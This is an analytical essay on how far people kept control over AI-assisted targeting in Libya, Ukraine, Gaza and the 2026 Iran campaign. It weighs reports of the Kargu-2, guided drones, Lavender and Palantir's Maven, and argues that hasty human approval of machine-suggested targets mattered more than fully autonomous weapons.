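In the wars since 2016, people have lost control more clearly by approving targets too quickly than by letting weapons choose them. Israeli intelligence officers described approvals in Gaza that took seconds. After American missiles killed 123 children at a school in Iran, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blamed several failures, including too much trust in targeting software. There is less evidence that a weapon has found and attacked people by itself. A United Nations panel suggested that this might have happened in Libya but did not establish it. In Ukraine, software steers many drones into their targets, but people still seem to choose most of those targets.

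### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A year later a UN panel of experts wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, steered either by an operator or by its own camera and software. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Several publications then reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time.

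The panel's words prove less than that. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints them beside an article from The Verge that explains why. The panel listed several kinds of weapon and did not attribute any attack to a Kargu-2. It described how operators had programmed the drones, but did not report that one had struck without a link to its operator or identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but the sentence seems to be about their Pantsir air defence systems. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also hitting these forces, which makes it harder to tell which weapon killed anyone.

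Specialists read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that software had picked the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed people. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised that machine learning let the drone attack vehicles and people. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported that, after the panel's report came out, STM denied the drone could strike autonomously.

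Somebody programmed and launched the drones, but outsiders do not know whether an operator then picked the targets. Witnesses could not have told, because a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", as Kallenborn put it. Investigators could tell the difference only from a record of the operator's commands, such as the sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

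Some experts thought the story was not news, since the Harpy had been choosing its own targets for decades. But the Harpy targets radars, and Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar. A weapon that relies on a camera and a recognition program might mistake that child for a soldier.

### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Russian and Ukrainian jamming can cut that link before the drone arrives. Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch:

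1. The pilot flies the drone towards the front and looks for a target on the video.
2. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen.
3. The software follows that vehicle in the camera's picture and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

A person has selected the vehicle, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive, much like a homing missile. According to the military newsletter Trench Art, short-range quadcopters were the first to get such guidance on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. In a Reuters report summarised by The Gaze, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and said "we wouldn't have reached it" without the extra guidance.

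Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated that about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5 per cent, had AI guidance, though the true number may have been much higher. She thought the armed forces wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million. Breaking Defense reported that guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as ordinary ones. An army that needs five ordinary drones for each hit would need fewer than two guided ones, so the software is worth buying even if it doubles the price of a drone.

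Breaking Defense expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" from a million such drones, which looks too high. A fleet of the same size would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits if half its drones became three or four times as accurate. The rest of the increase would have to come from more drones or bigger warheads.

Companies can add guidance software to drones quickly because they sell it separately from the aircraft. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone software that handles navigation, target recognition and the final approach on many types of drone.

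Bohdan, a pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. He expected more use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. These drones are an exception to the theory that jamming pushes armies to delegate control to machines, because the cable keeps the pilot in control until the drone hits. But a drone can carry only so much cable, so it can't reach targets far behind the front.

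### Do people still choose the targets in Ukraine?

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reviewed Russian and Ukrainian drones. It found that they generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and usually needed some communication with that operator.

The extent of human control is less clear for the Hornet, an American-designed loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, or about 110 a day (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). A defence source told Rozouvan that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That means one model carried out more than 5,000 AI-guided attacks in three months, compared with about 10,000 guided drones of all types bought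 in 2024.

Descriptions of the Hornet differ. Rozouvan writes that its camera system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes such drones as homing in "semi-autonomously". Both descriptions may be right for different missions. For an attack on a fuel depot, a planner can enter the location before launch, and no one has to make a further decision. A source in Russia's security services told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets on pre-programmed routes, but that operators actively control some of those sent against the most valuable targets.

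A lorry on a road 150 kilometres away is harder to plan for. Either a person picks it out over a working video link, or the software does. If a planner tells the Hornet drone to hit any military lorry on a certain road, it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. RSIS counts 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 alone, but it is unclear how many of them a person had selected.

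Ukraine has also begun to use AI in interceptors, small drones that chase the Shahed attack drones Russia sends against its cities. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since the previous November. With more autonomy, they could take off as soon as a radar detected an attack. These interceptors are the modern version of the Phalanx, and they raise few objections because their targets are machines. But Varenikova also reported that some Ukrainian AI systems can single out enemy soldiers. The Cape Cod drone could do a version of this in a mock village in 2016, and now an army at war has the capability. Whether such a drone attacks without human approval depends on its software and the army's orders.

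### Lists of names in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. His article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on sources in Israeli intelligence. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their accounts, the army had previously reserved such killings for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed, but it became much less selective after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

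Lavender produced names, officers approved them, and the air force bombed. But according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check why it had picked a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

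Such a check can achieve little. Suppose a list has 30,000 names and one in ten is wrong. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The check would remove any women that the software had marked by mistake, but would miss nearly all of the 3,000 errors if most were men who had never fought. If officers spent ten minutes on each name and read the intelligence, 30 of them could finish in the same four weeks.

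An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", The Conversation reported. The calculation suggests that properly reviewing a list of this size would have been laborious but possible, unless each case needed hours of work. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* gives likelier reasons for the hurry: automation bias, tired analysts, and pressure to produce and approve many targets.

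The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military describes its systems as tools for managing intelligence, not for deciding whom to attack, and rejects "outright" the claim that they served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

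The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because "must" describes a rule and Abraham's sources described what officers did. An army can require independent checks and still reward officers for approving more names. The army could help settle the matter by publishing how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected, but no such figures are public.

Opinio Juris also quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who argued that the purpose of such systems was "target expansion, not refinement". Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had warned in 2015 that cheap robots could multiply attacks. If Abraham's sources were right, software increased the number of targets in Gaza, and ordinary aircraft bombed them.

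### Maven on the first day in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The armed forces planned it with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does now:

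1. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists targets of a chosen type, such as missile batteries, and ranks them by importance. Anthropic's model Claude, added in late 2024, helped with this.
3. It suggests which unit should attack, with which weapons and from which direction.
4. An officer reviews the target and approves the strike.
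5. Afterwards it reads the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers were working at once, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. The campaign later slowed. By the White House's count, it had hit more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

It is also unclear how many of the first day's targets came from the software. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates, while The Decoder reported roughly 1,000 suggestions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

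### Why did missiles hit a school in Minab?

On the first morning, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same numbers and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

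The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances appear to have cut it off from the base next door, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The Decoder reported that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The database still listed the site as military seven years later.

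Everyone who has described the inquiry agrees that this old mistake was made, but they disagree about how much AI contributed to it. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common human error in wartime. The United States made a similar error in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had relied on faulty maps.

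Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The compound was probably on a target list that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had compiled over decades. People normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A simple internet search could have revealed the school, and software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the walls.

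Later reports put more blame on haste. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who described a series of preventable failures. One was an overreliance on Maven, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

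Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg found that Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. It also found that the Pentagon had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

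Some of the staff had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. So the officers may have been relying on the software for a check that Palantir thought they were doing themselves. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. By November it was promoting Maven with a focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

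These accounts are fairly consistent. People made the original mistake, and an inquiry that blames them for it is probably right. But Maven passed the mistake on, and the faster pace it made possible left people less time to catch the error. More time alone might not have been enough. As Albergotti points out, a reviewer with an outdated record and no older pictures to compare had little reason to doubt the record. The warnings that officers reportedly bypassed would have given the reviewer a reason.

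Air Force Times reported that Claude also helped draft legal justifications for the strikes. If the recommendation, the legal draft and the officer's screen all use the same outdated record, they will contain the same error and amount to a single check. The Patriot crews likewise made the same mistake as their computer in 2003.

The Pentagon has not confirmed any of these explanations. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years, according to Egypt Independent. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November.

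Officials and suppliers have mostly defended the use of AI by pointing to the person who approves a strike. General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was by then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude, said in June that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web, he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. Nobody has seriously claimed that a machine ordered the strike, so Petraeus was probably right. But his statement leaves open whether the person who approved the strike had any real chance to discover the school.

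### Which loss of control did people expect in 2016?

Humans can lose control in these wars when a machine chooses the target, or when a person approves a target too quickly to judge it.

| War | What the software did | What people did | Which loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Steered drones, and may have chosen their targets | Programmed and launched them; the rest is unknown | Possibly the machine's choice, but unproven |
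| Ukraine, 2025–26 | Flew the last stretch; some systems also recognised targets | Usually chose the target | Mostly neither, though unclear for some long-range strikes |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Produced names | Approved them, reportedly in about 20 seconds each | Hasty approval, which the army disputes |
| Iran, 2026 | Recommended targets and weapons | Approved each strike | Probably hasty approval, though the Pentagon has published no findings |

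The people who argued about autonomous weapons in 2016 foresaw both weapons that select their own targets and operators who trust a computer without checking it, but they wrote rules mainly for the first. Moyes and Scharre had both warned about the second, yet the open letter, the American directive and the United Nations talks in Geneva all concentrated on weapons that select their own targets. Lavender and Maven are not weapons in that sense, because they recommend targets and leave the attack to people. A treaty banning every autonomous weapon would have allowed Israel to use Lavender and the United States to use Maven in exactly the same way. The existing duty to verify targets would still have applied.

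Few people in 2016 predicted what would put human decision-makers under time pressure. Work and Kendall expected an enemy's faster machines to cause it, but the school in Minab had stood in the same place for years. The people who reviewed it as a target were short of time because commanders had ordered a very large attack for the first day.

Commanders had a military reason to strike quickly, since an enemy that loses its radars and headquarters on the first day finds it harder to hit back. But they could have attacked the air defences first and left fixed sites with old records for another day. Waiting 24 hours to strike a supposed naval compound would have been only a small military disadvantage, and might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph.

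As far as anyone knows, the flash war Scharre feared has not happened in any of these conflicts. Ukraine's interceptors fight Russian drones with little human input, but the two countries were already at war. The danger Scharre described arises in a crisis between states still at peace, so these four cases do not test it.

### How far have the weapons spread?

The open letter of 2015 predicted that autonomous weapons would spread to armies and then to terrorists and warlords, and it was right that they would be cheap. RSIS puts the manufacturing cost of drones like the Hornet in the thousands of dollars. At an assumed $5,000 each, the 10,000 that Ukraine used in three months would have cost $50 million, less than the price of one F-35 fighter. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that such weapons disrupt the traditional economics of warfare because they are precise, cheap and no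 danger to the operator.

The weapons have also reached smaller states, and so far war and commerce have done more to spread the technology than competition between Washington and Beijing. The scenario in the letter was that a major military power would push ahead and start the race. Turkey supplied the Kargu-2 to a Libyan government that controlled only part of its country. Ukraine fitted guidance software to drones so they could get through jamming, and bought Hornets from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By the time that company's drone appeared at a demonstration during a US military exercise in California in July 2026, Ukraine was launching it by the thousand.

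All this evidence is about cheap drones with machine guidance. Most of them attack targets that people choose, so they are not yet the weapons the letter proposed to ban, though better software and different orders could turn them into such weapons.

There is much less evidence about armed groups. Hamas, Hezbollah and others have had armed drones for years, but there is no well-documented case of such a group using one that selected its own targets, possibly because they gain less from autonomy than armies do. A group that wants to attack a fixed building can program a route to it, and one that attacks in a city may face little jamming, in which case remote control works well enough. Autonomy would help most if a few people wanted to launch hundreds of drones at once, which is the attack Russell fears.

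Guidance software that works on many types of aircraft would be easy to smuggle, and a group that got hold of one drone could copy it. The first attack using such software might also not be recognized as one. Police who found the wreckage of a quadcopter after an assassination might be unable to tell whether a person had picked the victim, which is the same problem the UN panel had in Libya.
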